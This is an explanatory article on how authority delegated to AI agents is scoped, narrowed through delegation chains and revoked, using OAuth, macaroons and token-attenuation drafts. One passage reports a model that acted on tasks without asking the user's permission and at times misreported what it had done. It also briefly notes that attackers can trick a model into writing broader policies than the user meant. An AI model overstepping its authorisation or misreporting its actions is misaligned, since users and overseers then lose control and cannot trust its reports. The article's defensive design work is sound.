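# Revoking and narrowing the authority delegated to AI agents

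## How an AI agent receives authority and passes it on

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that uses outside tools and services to pursue a goal on somebody's behalf with little supervision. To read a calendar or buy a ticket, it needs authority from the person or organisation it works for (the principal) and a way to prove that authority to the calendar service or the airline. Agents also assign parts of a job to other agents, which then need authority of their own. Engineers call this delegation, and they have two main ways to limit it after the principal has granted authority. One is a rule that no agent may pass on more authority than it received, and the other is a record that services can consult to see what authority the principal has withdrawn.

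Authorization, which matters most here, means deciding what somebody may do. It is separate from authentication, which means confirming who they are. For example, an airline can know exactly which agent is calling and still have no reason to let it spend the user's money.

### Tokens

Most of the mechanisms for delegating authority to AI agents are older than the agents themselves. OAuth 2.0 is the protocol behind the familiar screen on which a user lets one website use data held by another. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the typical case of an online calendar that needs to read the user's itinerary from an airline. Giving the calendar company the airline password would open the whole account. With OAuth, the user approves a specific kind of access, and the calendar receives a token to present whenever it needs the itinerary.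 OAuth's designers wanted this access to continue while the user is offline, which suits an agent working unattended but also means the user needs a way to end the access later.

A token is a signed data object that specifies what its holder may do, for how long and under what conditions. Its scope is the set of actions it permits, including limits on their arguments, such as a maximum price. The issuer, which OAuth calls the authorization server, is the service that creates the token. The enforcement point is the component that receives a request, checks the token and permits or refuses the action. In the itinerary case, it is on the airline's side.

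A token can be trusted because its issuer signs it. The issuer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature over the token's contents, and anybody with the public key can check that the signature matches the contents. If an agent changes a limit of 800 to 8,000, the check fails and the enforcement point refuses the token. The enforcement point can do this check without calling the issuer, which is fast and convenient but also causes much of the difficulty with withdrawal. A valid signature shows only that the issuer once made the grant, and it remains valid even if the user later changes their mind.

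Expiry is the simplest remedy. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard for trading one token for another, recommends that the issuer state each new token's lifetime in seconds. The token in its worked example lasts one minute. Once a token expires, the enforcement point refuses it without having to be notified. However, the issuer must estimate in advance how long the job will take. If the lifetime is too short, the agent stalls partway through the job, and if it is too long, a stolen or unwanted token stays usable.

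Theft matters so much because many tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone with a copy can use. A token can instead be bound to a key. It then names a public key, and its holder must sign each request with the matching private key. This is called proof of possession. Somebody who copies a key-bound token out of a log file cannot use it without the private key. OAuth has a standard for this, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) lists among the existing building blocks for agents that act on behalf of users.

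### A trip with three agents

Suppose a user asks an assistant, A, to arrange a trip. The issuer creates the first token, called the root token, which sets the maximum authority that any later token in the chain can carry.

| Part of the root token | What the user has authorised |
|---|---|
| Holder | Assistant A |
| Actions | Read the calendar, search flights, make payments |
| Limit on payments | Up to $800 |
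| Permitted payees | AirOne, RailCo or HotelPlus |
| Lifetime | Four hours |
| Re-delegations | At most two |

An agent re-delegates when it passes on some of the authority it has received. Suppose assistant A's authority may be re-delegated twice. A engages a specialist flight agent, B, which is the first re-delegation. B finds a fare and engages a payment agent, C, which is the second, so C may not re-delegate. If each agent gets its own token, A's token is the parent of B's, and B's is the parent of C's. The three tokens in order form the delegation chain.

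The root token grants more authority than the job will turn out to need, because the user expects to pay for a flight, or perhaps a train, but doesn't yet know which company or what price. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a basic difficulty. The agent's plan is often incomplete when the user hands over authority, so the grant has to leave the agent room to discover what the task requires while still limiting what it can do next. Most of the uncertainty is gone by the time C is involved. C has to pay one fare to one company and has little need for calendar access.

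Zhou and Zhang also point out that permission at one boundary doesn't carry over to the next. An agent allowed to read a document may have no right to send it to others. In the trip example, A has the right to read the calendar, but whether A may forward it to B needs a separate decision.

### Delegation and impersonation

Jones and colleagues distinguish two arrangements that C could use when it pays AirOne. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both the agent and the user whose rights it is using. Under impersonation, the token identifies only the user, so as far as AirOne can tell it is dealing with the user in person, and the record of who acted is lost. Impersonation doesn't necessarily give the agent more power, because an issuer can still limit it in scope or time, or allow it only once.

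Jones and colleagues support both. A client asking for a new token must supply one that identifies the party it acts for, and may also supply one that identifies the acting party. Even when the client sends the second token, the issuer decides whether to name both parties in the new one. The issuer can also record a whole chain of delegation in a field called "act" (for actor). McGuinness argues that existing standards still lack a consistent way to represent these relationships across different kinds of token, and proposes one. His document is an individual Internet-Draft, submitted to the internet's standards body but not endorsed by it.

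The case against letting agents impersonate users is mostly about investigating what happened after something goes wrong. *Beyond Chatbots* (Security Boulevard, 2025), summarising a white paper on agent identity from the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards group, says impersonation makes forensic investigation "nearly impossible" because nobody can tell the user's actions from the agent's. This trade-press wording is probably a little strong, as a service may have other clues, but the concern seems right. The first requirement in *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a preprint from two Huawei researchers, is that an agent have its own identity and act only under a user's delegation.

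An agent can also impersonate its user without anyone choosing this. In their 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, South and colleagues discuss Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked through a web browser. Users could log in to sites for it, and the browser then kept the login as a cookie, a small file that marks later visits as coming from the same account. Such a session looks much like the user's own to the website. South and colleagues objected that this limited the user's ability to revoke access, control permissions or audit the agent's actions.

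Something similar can happen between agents. Suppose A copies its own credential to B instead of using child tokens, and B copies it to C. C only needs to pay one fare, but the credential also lets it open the calendar and pay HotelPlus. When C buys the fare, AirOne's log shows A making the purchase. The limit of two re-delegations also stops working, because no enforcement point sees the copying, and C could copy the same token to more agents. If the user discovers that C is misbehaving, they can't revoke its access without also cutting off A and B, because all three use the same token.

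If the token is bound to A's key, B can't use a copy of the token alone, because it doesn't have the key to sign with. But A can still send the private key along with the token, which lets B and C sign as A and leaves the records as misleading as before. It is cleaner to give each agent a separate token that names it. An issuer can create that token on request, or the agents can add signed links to a chain themselves.

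### A proposal from 2025

In January 2025, South and colleagues from MIT, Oxford and other institutions proposed one of the earlier detailed designs for delegating authority to agents. They argue for it but report no experiments. The design builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets a service confirm who a user is, and uses three tokens.

- An ID token for the user, the same kind that ordinary website logins already use, from an identity provider such as Google.
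- An agent-ID token describing the agent. It can hold just a unique identifier, or go further and include documentation of the system's capabilities and limits.
- A delegation token, which the user signs and which authorises that agent to act for that user.

The user first logs in to the provider, then registers the agent there (the agent's vendor could do this automatically), and then issues the delegation token. This token refers to the user's token and the agent's token, for instance by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from their contents, so that nobody can substitute another user or agent without detection. An airline that receives the delegation token checks that both references are valid before granting access. This is full delegation because both the user and the agent are on record.

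South and colleagues distinguish between limiting an agent's tasks ("draft a financial report") and limiting its resources (this folder, that database). They rely mostly on resource limits, because resources are easier to list and ordinary software can enforce the list. A user might write that the agent may read and edit a certain project's directories but must stay out of the financial folders. A language model turns that sentence into a formal policy, which the user reviews before it takes effect. South and colleagues admit that this translation can go wrong and that a tired user may miss the error. An attacker might also trick the model into writing a broader policy than the user intended.

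South and colleagues spend less time on how one agent passes authority to another. In their example, a project-management agent, Alice, forwards a request for financial data to an accounting agent, Bob, with a plain-language description of what the user has authorised. Bob replies with a structured interpretation of that description, such as read-only access to two columns of the 2025 transactions, and either the user or Alice approves it. This leaves a good audit trail, but it seems weaker as a limit on authority than the rest of the design. Bob drafts the terms of its own authority, Alice may be the one to approve them, and the paper defines no mechanical test for whether Bob's permissions fall within Alice's.

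South and colleagues say even less about withdrawal. They write that the delegation token should specify conditions of validity, "such as expiration time or revocation endpoints". A revocation endpoint is a web address that handles withdrawals. In one of their use cases, the organisation periodically replaces its tokens so that stale ones don't accumulate. They add that OpenID Connect software already has well-tested support for revocation, while the main decentralised alternative, the W3C's Verifiable Credentials, would need extra work to match it at scale. They don't discuss what should happen to Bob's access when the user withdraws Alice's.

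The conference version lists objections to the whole approach: it adds friction, it may entrench the large identity providers and let them see everything a user's agents do, and small developers may find it impractical and settle for something simpler. South and colleagues answer that an imperfect system would still improve on current practice. That answer seems fair but limited. Ibrahim and Li consider OAuth a poor fit for agents that delegate to further agents, because each step needs another nested token and a token's contents stay fixed after the issuer creates it, even if circumstances change. They would rather re-evaluate the delegation at each request.

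### Why the limits sit outside the model

Telling A to stay under $800 would be simpler, but it works only if the model follows the instruction, and asking the model afterwards what it did works only if it reports honestly. OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 after internal safety tests. The model had pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and had at times failed to disclose accurately what it had done, according to the Reuters report in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. An enforcement point that refuses a payment of $801 doesn't depend on the model's obedience or honesty. South and colleagues argue that it therefore still constrains an agent that somebody has tricked or that is itself misaligned.

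### What the user still needs to know

The user with three agents still needs to know how much of the root token's authority B and C may receive, and how to take it back.

Expiry alone is a poor way to take authority back. Zhou and Zhang warn that a delegated agent can carry on after its parent has changed plan. The standard way of obtaining a new token from an old one doesn't prevent this. Jones and colleagues specify that the exchange creates no tight link between the two tokens, and they let each deployment decide whether revoking one also revokes the other. So if the user cancels the trip after an hour and withdraws A's token, C may still be able to pay AirOne until C's token expires.

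## What it means for a child's scope to be a subset

The obvious rule for A, B and C is that no agent may pass on more than it holds. Software can check that rule only if it has an exact meaning. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, gives it one by treating a token's scope as a set. For a token T, the set C(T) contains every pair of a tool and arguments that T permits. (The C here stands for capability and has nothing to do with agent C.) A tool is a function an agent can call, such as the payment function, and its arguments are the values the agent supplies, such as an amount and a payee. The set for A's token includes the pair (pay, $420 to AirOne) but not (pay, $900 to AirOne). The rule is then:

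C(child) ⊆ C(parent)

A child token's scope is a subset of its parent's when the parent token permits every call that the child token permits. The relation is transitive, so if agent C's scope lies inside B's, and B's lies inside A's, then C's lies inside A's. Checking that each token's scope is a subset of its parent's is therefore enough to keep the whole chain within the root token's scope.

Niyikiza's document is an individual Internet-Draft from June 2026. Niyikiza works at Tenuo, the company behind the reference implementation. The draft gives separate comparison rules for each type, so readers can see where the rules are strict and where they are awkward.

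### Comparing descriptions instead of lists

Checkers compare the descriptions of the two sets, because listing every member would be impractical or impossible. A can choose among 80,001 whole-cent amounts from zero to $800 and three payees, which makes 240,003 possible payments. Its flight searches can contain any text, so their number has no limit. One comparison is enough to check all the payment amounts, because 500 is less than 800 and so every payment of up to $500 is also a payment of up to $800.

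Requiring a child's scope to be a subset of its parent's works only where software can determine which of two descriptions is narrower. Plain OAuth scopes don't allow this comparison, because they are lists of text strings whose meaning each service defines for itself. Nothing in the strings establishes that "payments.small" is narrower than "payments", though a person might guess it.

*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026), an individual draft from August, requires a verifier to compare scope strings byte for byte, because two verifiers with different matching rules could disagree about the same chain. In its worked example, a person lets an agent read bookings, create bookings and authorise payments, and the agent drops the payment permission when it engages a second agent. That works well, but an agent can only drop whole permissions. To lower A's $800 limit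 to $500 for B, somebody would have to define a separate string for the lower limit. The root token would then have to list both strings, since B's must match one of A's exactly.

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), a September draft whose author works at a company called Attenu, builds some hierarchy into scope names. The scope "crm.*" covers "crm.read" and anything else that starts with "crm.", but not "crmx.read". Amounts and similar limits go in a separate list.

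### The comparison rules

Niyikiza attaches constraints to individual arguments and defines, for each type of constraint, when a child's version is at least as restrictive as its parent's.

| Type of constraint | When the child's version is valid | Example from the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | The parent has the same value, or a range or allowed list that includes it | $420, under a range of $0 to $500 |
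| Range | Neither end is looser than the parent's | $0 to $500, under $0 to $800 |
| Allowed list | Every item is also on the parent's list | AirOne and RailCo, under all three payees |
| Excluded list | It keeps all the parent's exclusions and may add more | Exclude HotelPlus and RailCo, under exclude HotelPlus |
| Conjunction (all conditions must hold) | Each parent condition has its own match that is at least as restrictive; extra conditions are fine | Add "not RailCo" to an existing pair of conditions |

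A parent can also use a wildcard, which accepts any value, and a child may replace it with any other constraint. Niyikiza defines three more constraint types. One accepts a value that meets any of several conditions, and the other two apply to arguments that are lists.

Adding exclusions narrows a scope, unlike adding to any other part of it, since a longer list of forbidden payees leaves fewer permitted ones. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a preprint on delegation between agents, also treats exclusions differently. It combines two scopes by keeping only the resources, actions and classes of data that both permit, but it keeps every combination of actions that either prohibits.

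An enforcement point must refuse any pairing of constraint types that the draft doesn't expressly allow. The draft has nine types, which make 81 possible pairings of parent and child, and its rules allow 19 of them. Suppose A's token lists three payees, AirOne, RailCo and HotelPlus, and A gives B a token that permits any payee except HotelPlus. A intends to leave B with AirOne and RailCo, but the payment service may accept thousands of other payees, and B could pay all of them. The enforcement point can't determine whether the service accepts other payees, so it refuses B's token.

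The rules reject some child scopes that really are narrower than the parent's. If the parent permits any payee except HotelPlus and the child permits exactly AirOne, the child is a subset, but the rules don't allow an exact value under an excluded list. If an issuer writes the root token's payee limit as a bare exclusion, no later agent can narrow it to one named company. The issuer can avoid this by wrapping the exclusion in a conjunction from the start, so that a child can keep it and add "exactly AirOne" as a further condition.

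When a parent token joins conditions with "and", the child must carry a separate matching condition for each one. If the parent requires an amount of at most $800 and also at most $600, the enforcement point must refuse a child whose only condition is at most $500, even though that limit satisfies both. The rule for ranges is less clear. The draft lets a boundary become more exclusive but not less, so if the parent permits amounts below $800, excluding $800 itself, it isn't entirely clear that a child may permit amounts up to and including $500. The sensible reading is that this restriction applies only when the two limits are equal.

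These false refusals seem acceptable, since a rewritten token or a failed payment does less harm than authority the user never granted. It is still partly an open question whether the rules ever accept a child they shouldn't. Niyikiza describes the comparison rules as the novel part of the design and reports that formal verification is still in progress. An automated search of the set-based types found no counterexample with up to eight constraints and eight values. That search would catch many simple mistakes, but it isn't a proof, and it comes from the developers.

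### Why a child can't add or drop an argument

Suppose B's token limits the amount and the payee. The draft forbids B from giving C a token that also requires the currency to be US dollars, even though the extra restriction seems harmless.

This is because once a token restricts any argument of a tool, each call must supply exactly the arguments the token lists. B's token therefore permits only calls with an amount and a payee, while C's would permit only calls with an amount, a payee and a currency. No call fits both descriptions, so the calls C's token would permit aren't a subset of those B's permits. Dropping an argument fails for the same reason. If C's token omits the payee, it permits only calls without one, and B's token permits none of those.

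The restriction doesn't apply if the parent has left a tool's arguments completely open, as A's token does for flight searches. A can then limit B to one departure date, though it must also name every other argument the search needs and mark the free ones with wildcards. An issuer who expects someone to fix the currency later can name it in the root token with a wildcard. Every payment must then specify a currency, because the core rules have no optional arguments.

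In Asor's draft, by contrast, a quantity with no stated limit is unbounded, so a child may add limits but not remove them. This is easier for agents because the issuer doesn't have to anticipate everything they will need. However, if the payment service later adds a field for tips, Asor's rules leave it unlimited, while Niyikiza's closed list makes the enforcement point refuse any payment that includes it. The closed list is probably the better default for payments.

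### Expiry and depth

C(T) contains only calls, not times, so Niyikiza limits lifetime separately. A child must satisfy the subset rule, and it also can't be issued before its parent or expire after it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a preprint describing an architecture for systems of many agents, also treats scope and expiry separately. It adds that a child's budget can't exceed what remains of its parent's, which can't be checked by comparing the two tokens alone.

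To limit depth, each token carries its position in the chain and the maximum position the chain may reach. The root token has position 0, and each child's position is one higher than its parent's. A child may lower the maximum but not raise it, and its position may not exceed the maximum. A's token has a maximum of 2, which enforces the user's limit of two re-delegations. If A had lowered the maximum to 1 when it engaged B, B could not have engaged C.

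### The trip worked through

Suppose the user authorises A at 10:00. B gets a 30-minute permission to pay up to $500 to AirOne or RailCo, and C gets a five-minute permission to pay exactly $420 to AirOne.

| | A's token | B's token | C's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Read calendar, search flights, pay | Search flights, pay | Pay |
| Amount | $0 to $800 | $0 to $500 | Exactly $420 |
| Payee | AirOne, RailCo or HotelPlus | AirOne or RailCo | Exactly AirOne |
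| Valid | 10:00 to 14:00 | 10:20 to 10:50 | 10:30 to 10:35 |
| Position and maximum | 0 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 2 |

Each column satisfies the rules relative to the column on its left. The lower limit of $0 also matters, because without it the range would accept negative amounts, which a badly built payment service might treat as transfers in the other direction.

B could instead have issued C any of these tokens, all of them invalid:

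- A token to pay AirOne or HotelPlus. It breaks the rule for allowed lists, because HotelPlus isn't on B's list. It makes no difference that A's token includes HotelPlus, since the comparison is with B's.
- A token that fixes the amount at $420 and omits the payee. It breaks the rule that parent and child must name the same arguments.
- A token that expires at 11:00. It breaks the expiry rule, because B's own token ends at 10:50, even though A's runs until 14:00.

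In all three cases the enforcement point must refuse the whole chain, even if C asks only to pay AirOne $420 at 10:31, which a valid token would have allowed.

### Subset or strict subset

A child's scope can be the same as its parent's, because every set is a subset of itself. "Narrowing" therefore doesn't always reduce authority, as it would if the rule required a strict subset, which has to leave something out. Niyikiza allows a child with the same tools, limits and expiry as its parent because an agent may need to hand its job to a subprocess or move it to a new key. Niyikiza also concedes that such a child does nothing for least privilege (the principle that an agent should hold only the authority it needs) and lets enforcement points log it as an anomaly.

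A strict rule on actions would make these handovers impossible for an agent with one permission. C's token permits a single call, and the only strict subset of a one-member set is the empty set. Even if the depth limit allowed another child, C could give its replacement only a token that permits nothing. C's easiest workaround would be to share its token and private key, which separate tokens should prevent. Niyikiza warns that depth limits that are too low push agents towards reusing broader tokens, and the same argument seems to apply here.

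Applying the strict rule to scope and lifetime together fixes the handover, but the rule then restricts almost nothing. Suppose B's token expires at 10:50:00 and B issues a child token with identical permissions that expires at 10:49:59. The child has strictly less authority, but losing one second would not hinder an attacker. Spending limits have the same problem, since $499.99 is strictly below $500.

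To reduce risk, a strict rule would have to specify which authority the child loses. Ideally, it would remove everything the child's task doesn't need, but an enforcement point can't check that because it has access only to the tokens. The issuer would have to supply a rule that can be checked. For example, it could write into the root token that calendar access stops at A, or that any payment token at position 2 must name one payee and one exact amount. Such rules would prevent the one-second trick, but the issuer would have to predict how the agents will divide the work.

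*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, describes a monitor that sits outside the language model and approves each delegation and each movement of data. A grant covers a purpose, a set of data labels, a set of operations, a set of destinations and a number of remaining re-delegations. According to the preprint, each child "strictly shrinks at least one" of these. But in its formal condition the first four may all stay the same, and only the number of remaining re-delegations must fall. That number falls at every re-delegation anyway, so a child with all of its parent's permissions passes. By that standard Niyikiza's rule is also strict, because a child with equal permissions still uses up one position in the chain.

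This probably matters little in practice for Tran-Truong and colleagues. In the attack they call authority amplification, a delegate creates a child with a purpose, label, operation or destination that its own grant lacks, and a non-strict comparison is enough to stop it.

Other proposals use the same non-strict rule but describe it in stronger terms. Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, promises "explicit scope reduction at each delegation hop", but the formula uses ⊆ and the text allows a scope "equal to or narrower than" the parent's. *Bounded Agents* describes the result of combining two scopes as always narrower, but then notes that the operation is idempotent, so combining a scope with itself leaves it unchanged. In Hassan's abstract, each link narrows the scope, but the rule requires only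 a subset. Readers should take "narrowing" in these documents to mean "not widening" unless the formula shows otherwise.

### When software can decide whether one scope contains another

An enforcement point can check a payment by testing one amount and one payee, but to check a child token, it has to establish that the parent permits every payment the child could permit. This takes a few comparisons when the scopes are ranges and lists. When they are conditions written in a general programming language, no procedure can give the right answer in every case. Containment (whether one set lies inside another) is therefore decidable for some policy languages, meaning that some procedure always finishes with the correct answer, and undecidable for others.

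Niyikiza lets people register new types of constraint, but each must come with a comparison procedure that always finishes and is both sound and deterministic. Sound means that whenever the procedure accepts a child, every value that passes the child's constraint also passes the parent's. Deterministic means that two independent implementations always give the same answer. The procedure may still reject some children whose constraints are narrower than the parent's.

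Niyikiza illustrates this with a constraint that confines an agent to one folder. A child is valid if its folder is the parent's folder or lies beneath it. The procedure must resolve any ".." steps before comparing paths, because "/data/reports/../payroll" begins with "/data/reports" but leads to the payroll folder. Containment is harder to check for text patterns, which are usually written as regular expressions. It is decidable, but the known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. A registrant could instead use a simpler test that accepts a child only if its pattern is identical to the parent's or is a single string that matches the parent's. This test is fast and never accepts an invalid child, but it rejects many valid ones.

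Implementations can disagree about whether a child's scope is a subset of its parent's because of details as small as a unit of time. Hassan's draft includes conditions such as the minimum age of a credential, which a child may raise from 90 days to 180 but not lower. Hassan allows days and years, with a year fixed at 365 days, but not months, because months vary in length and two verifiers could reach different answers.

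A richer language can express more constraints, but somebody must write and justify the procedure for comparing them. As Niyikiza points out when discussing Cedar, a policy language that is easier to analyse than most, being able to decide individual requests isn't enough to compare scopes. Each enforcement point must also implement the new constraint type or refuse every chain that uses it. If a hotel's payment service supports a constraint and AirOne's doesn't, a token with that constraint works at the hotel but fails at AirOne. For an agent that deals with many unrelated companies, a few simple types that every company supports may well be more useful than an elegant language that few support.

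### Intersection instead of comparison

Designers can avoid the containment problem by never comparing parent and child. If a child can only add conditions, and the enforcement point tests every condition in the chain at the time of the request, the child can't permit anything its parent forbids. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, work this way, and Niyikiza contrasts their free-form conditions with the draft's structured ones. The condition language can then be arbitrarily expressive, as long as the enforcement point can evaluate the conditions on a single request. But nobody can determine the child's authority from the child token alone.

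Asor names SPKI, a certificate system described in RFC 2693 in 1999, as an ancestor. Each SPKI certificate carried a tag stating what its holder could do. To find what a chain authorised, a verifier intersected its tags, keeping only what they had in common, and did the same with the certificates' validity periods. Claiming too much did not invalidate a certificate, because the intersection removed the excess. If B gave C a certificate for AirOne and HotelPlus, C could pay AirOne, whereas under Niyikiza's rules C could pay nobody.

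The recent proposals borrow from both approaches. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a preprint on containing compromised agents, limits an agent's authority to the intersection of every scope on the path to it, and treats this as an established constraint rather than a new contribution. Asor applies intersection when an agent creates a token, so the child receives only what the parent's authority and the request have in common. The enforcement point later checks that each child's scope is a subset of its parent's and refuses the chain if one isn't.

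Asor's combination seems sensible. Intersecting the scopes at creation keeps an honest agent from failing because it asked for slightly too much, and refusal at the enforcement point exposes a token that somebody built incorrectly or tampered with. But an agent may receive less than it requested and discover this only when a payment fails, unless the software reports what was left out.

### Who decides what counts as narrower

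All of these methods assume that somebody has already ranked the permissions. Ibrahim and Li argue that the ranking is specific to each domain. A scope may refer to an action such as deleting a document, a resource such as medical data, or a combination such as editing a budget report, and no general rule ranks them all. Their model takes part of the ranking from how organisations arrange resources, with documents inside folders and folders inside workspaces, and leaves the rest to whoever writes the policy.

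Niyikiza doesn't really contradict this. Numbers and lists have the same order everywhere, so the core rules cover them, and domain knowledge goes into registered extensions. The trip needs very little domain knowledge as long as the limits concern dollars and named companies, but it would need more if the user wanted to restrict the class of travel. A token for economy fares is a subset of a token for business fares only if the business token also permits economy, even though economy might count as narrower because it costs less. Asor provides a constraint for ordered categories, in which a child's value may not rank above its parent's. Its example is data that may go nowhere, only inside the organisation, or anywhere. Somebody still has to define that ranking, and every enforcement point has to use the same one.

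*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies the unsolved problem as this translation, rather than the token format. A task stated in ordinary language, and the decisions that follow from it, must be turned into something an enforcement point can enforce. The choice of categories matters as much as their order. The guarantees in *Bounded Agents* hold for types of action, so the mapping from tools to types determines how fine the control can be. If that mapping puts buying a ticket and cancelling one under the same type, B can't let C buy tickets without also letting it cancel them.

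## How a chain of narrowed tokens is issued and checked

Either the issuer creates every token, including those for B and C, or each agent creates the next one without contacting the issuer. In both cases, AirOne has to confirm that each token stays within its parent's limits. Who creates the tokens affects who must be online, whom AirOne has to trust and how much AirOne learns about the user's plans.

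### When the issuer makes every token

In OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693, by Jones and colleagues), the issuer makes each new token. Suppose A has sent B its token and B wants one of its own. B sends the issuer A's token as the "subject token" and can add an "actor token" of its own. B can also specify the service where it will use the new token and the scope it wants. The issuer checks the request, applies its own policy and signs a new token. If the scope it grants differs from the one B requested, it must tell B.

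When C exchanges B's token in the same way, the issuer can nest the actors in the "act" field. C's token then names the user as its subject and C as the current actor, with B inside C's entry and A inside B's. AirOne may use only the current actor and the token's top-level fields to decide whether to allow a payment. As Asor points out, the earlier actors are listed for audit and do not limit C's authority.

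Under RFC 8693, the issuer's policy determines who may exchange a token, when the new token expires, and whether it is narrower than the old one. The standard has no subset rule, so an issuer could exchange B's $500 token for an $800 one and still comply. This freedom is partly justified because an exchange may move from one service's scope names to another's, where "subset" has no obvious meaning. But AirOne sees only the resulting token. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, object that a service can't tell from the final scope whether earlier steps narrowed or widened the authority.

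The design works well when the issuer is careful and easy to reach. AirOne has to verify only one signature, and an issuer that knows the user has cancelled the trip can refuse to make C's token. But every re-delegation requires a network call to the issuer. Niyikiza objects that because the issuer must take part in every delegation, agents can't hand over work when it is unavailable.

### Macaroons

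Birgisson and colleagues designed macaroons so that a holder can narrow a token without the issuer's help. Macaroons use a keyed hash called HMAC, which combines a secret key and a message into a short tag. Anyone with the key can compute the tag for a message, but the key can't be recovered from the tag.

Suppose AirOne issues its own macaroons and keeps a secret root key, K. It gives each macaroon an identifier and computes a starting tag:

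sig_0 = HMAC(K, identifier)

Each restriction, called a caveat, then produces a new tag, with the previous tag as the key:

sig_i = HMAC(sig_(i-1), caveat_i)

| Holder | Caveats in the macaroon | Tag the holder receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | At most $800 | sig_1 |
| B | At most $800; at most $500 | sig_2 |
| C | At most $800; at most $500; exactly $420 | sig_3 |

A computes sig_2 from sig_1 and the $500 caveat, then sends B the new tag without the old one. B does the same for C. When C asks to pay, AirOne starts from K, recomputes the tags in order and compares the last one with C's. If they match and the payment satisfies all three caveats, AirOne accepts it.

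C can add a fourth caveat because the only key it needs is sig_3. To remove the $420 caveat, C would have to present sig_2, which B never sent and which C can't recover from sig_3. Editing the caveat would also fail, because AirOne would compute a different tag.

AirOne needs K to check a macaroon, and anybody with K can also create one. This does no harm while AirOne checks only macaroons that it issued. But suppose the user's own issuer creates one for use at AirOne, RailCo and HotelPlus. If all three companies get the key, RailCo could forge a macaroon to spend the user's money at AirOne. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes this as "making every verifier a potential forger". Otherwise, the companies must ask somebody who has the key to check the macaroon. An ordinary macaroon is also a bearer token.

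### Chains of public-key signatures

Biscuit, a later token format, replaces the keyed hash with public-key signatures, so a verifier needs only the issuer's public key, which can't be used to create tokens. A Biscuit token is a series of blocks. The issuer signs the first, and each block contains the public key that will verify the next. The holder receives the matching private key with the token. An agent that adds a block signs it with that private key, generates a new pair of keys and passes on only the new private key. C therefore can't go back to B's broader token, just as it couldn't with a macaroon. The restrictions are written in a variant of Datalog, a logic-programming language, so every verifier has to run a Datalog engine.

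Niyikiza's draft instead uses keys that belong to the agents. The root token contains A's public key. To delegate to B, A writes a narrower token containing B's public key and signs it with A's private key. B then does the same for C. The issuer isn't involved after it issues the root token and keeps no record of the later tokens, so it may not know that C exists. C sends AirOne all three tokens, because AirOne can't check the narrowing without them.

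### Checking C's payment

At 10:31, C asks to pay AirOne $420. AirOne has the three tokens, a signed statement from C and the issuer's public key. In Niyikiza's procedure, it makes these checks and refuses the payment if any of them fails:

1. **Root signature.** AirOne verifies A's token with the issuer's public key. It also confirms that the token's position is 0 and that it claims no parent.
2. **Child signatures.** It verifies B's token with the public key in A's token, and C's token with the public key in B's. This establishes that the holder of each parent token created the child.
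3. **Parent hash.** B's token must contain a hash of A's token, and C's must contain a hash of B's.
4. **Depth.** The positions must be 0, 1 and 2, and none may exceed the maximum of 2.
5. **Time.** None of the tokens may have expired, and each child's lifetime must fall within its parent's.
6. **Subset.** AirOne compares B's scope with A's, then C's with B's, using the comparison rules for each type of constraint.
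7. **The request itself.** The payment must fall within C's scope, which permits exactly $420 to AirOne.
8. **Proof of possession.** C's statement must identify C's token, the payment tool, the exact arguments and the time. AirOne verifies it with the public key in C's token and confirms that the arguments match the request.

AirOne must verify each token's signature before it reads the rest of the token, so that an attacker can't overload the software with malformed data. Before verifying the signatures, it may extract only the token identifiers, to refuse a chain that contains the same token twice. Niyikiza also recommends size limits of 64 KB for a token and 256 KB for a chain.

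No step requires a call to the issuer, so Niyikiza describes the verification as offline. That description fits the payment less well than the chain, because AirOne also has to guard against repeated requests. C's statement stays valid for about 30 seconds on either side of its timestamp, so somebody who intercepts it could submit it again. Repeating a flight search does little harm, but repeating the payment costs another $420. For actions like payments, Niyikiza requires AirOne to keep a record of the statements it has already accepted, and if AirOne runs several payment servers, they have to share that record.

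AirOne learns from this procedure only that the holder of one key delegated authority to the holder of another. Someone else has to connect those keys to a person or a company. Niyikiza deliberately leaves the user's name out of the token format, because a delegating agent could enter any name it liked.

### What the parent hash prevents

AirOne has already checked that A signed B's token, but the parent hash still matters when A holds more than one grant.

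Suppose the trip is a holiday, and A also has a root token for a business trip that the user's employer will pay for. Both root tokens contain A's public key and allow payments of up to $800 to AirOne. A makes B's token from the holiday token. B has a copy of the business token from an earlier job, and sends AirOne that token followed by its own.

Without the hash, this false chain could pass every check. A's key signed B's token, B's position is one below the root, and B's scope and expiry fall within the business token's limits. AirOne would record the holiday flight as part of the business trip and might charge the employer. Withdrawing the holiday grant wouldn't necessarily stop B, because B's chain would no longer contain that grant.

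B can't spend more than its own token allows in either case, but the payment now belongs to a different task, with different approvals and history. Niyikiza calls this grant-context substitution. To prevent it, A puts a SHA-256 hash of the holiday token's signed contents into B's token. The business token has different contents and therefore a different hash, so AirOne refuses the false chain. The hash doesn't protect against a dishonest or confused A, which holds both grants and can make B's token from the wrong one.

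### Madden's objection

Niyikiza announced the draft on the OAuth working group's mailing list on 15 June 2026. Neil Madden (2026) replied the same day, asking why the design didn't simply use macaroons. Adding a caveat to a macaroon removes the earlier tag, so a recipient can't get back to the broader token. In Niyikiza's design, however, C receives A's token as part of the chain, and that token remains valid. Madden could see that the last token in the chain required proof of possession, but not that the earlier ones did, so he asked what would prevent C from replaying A's token to another agent.

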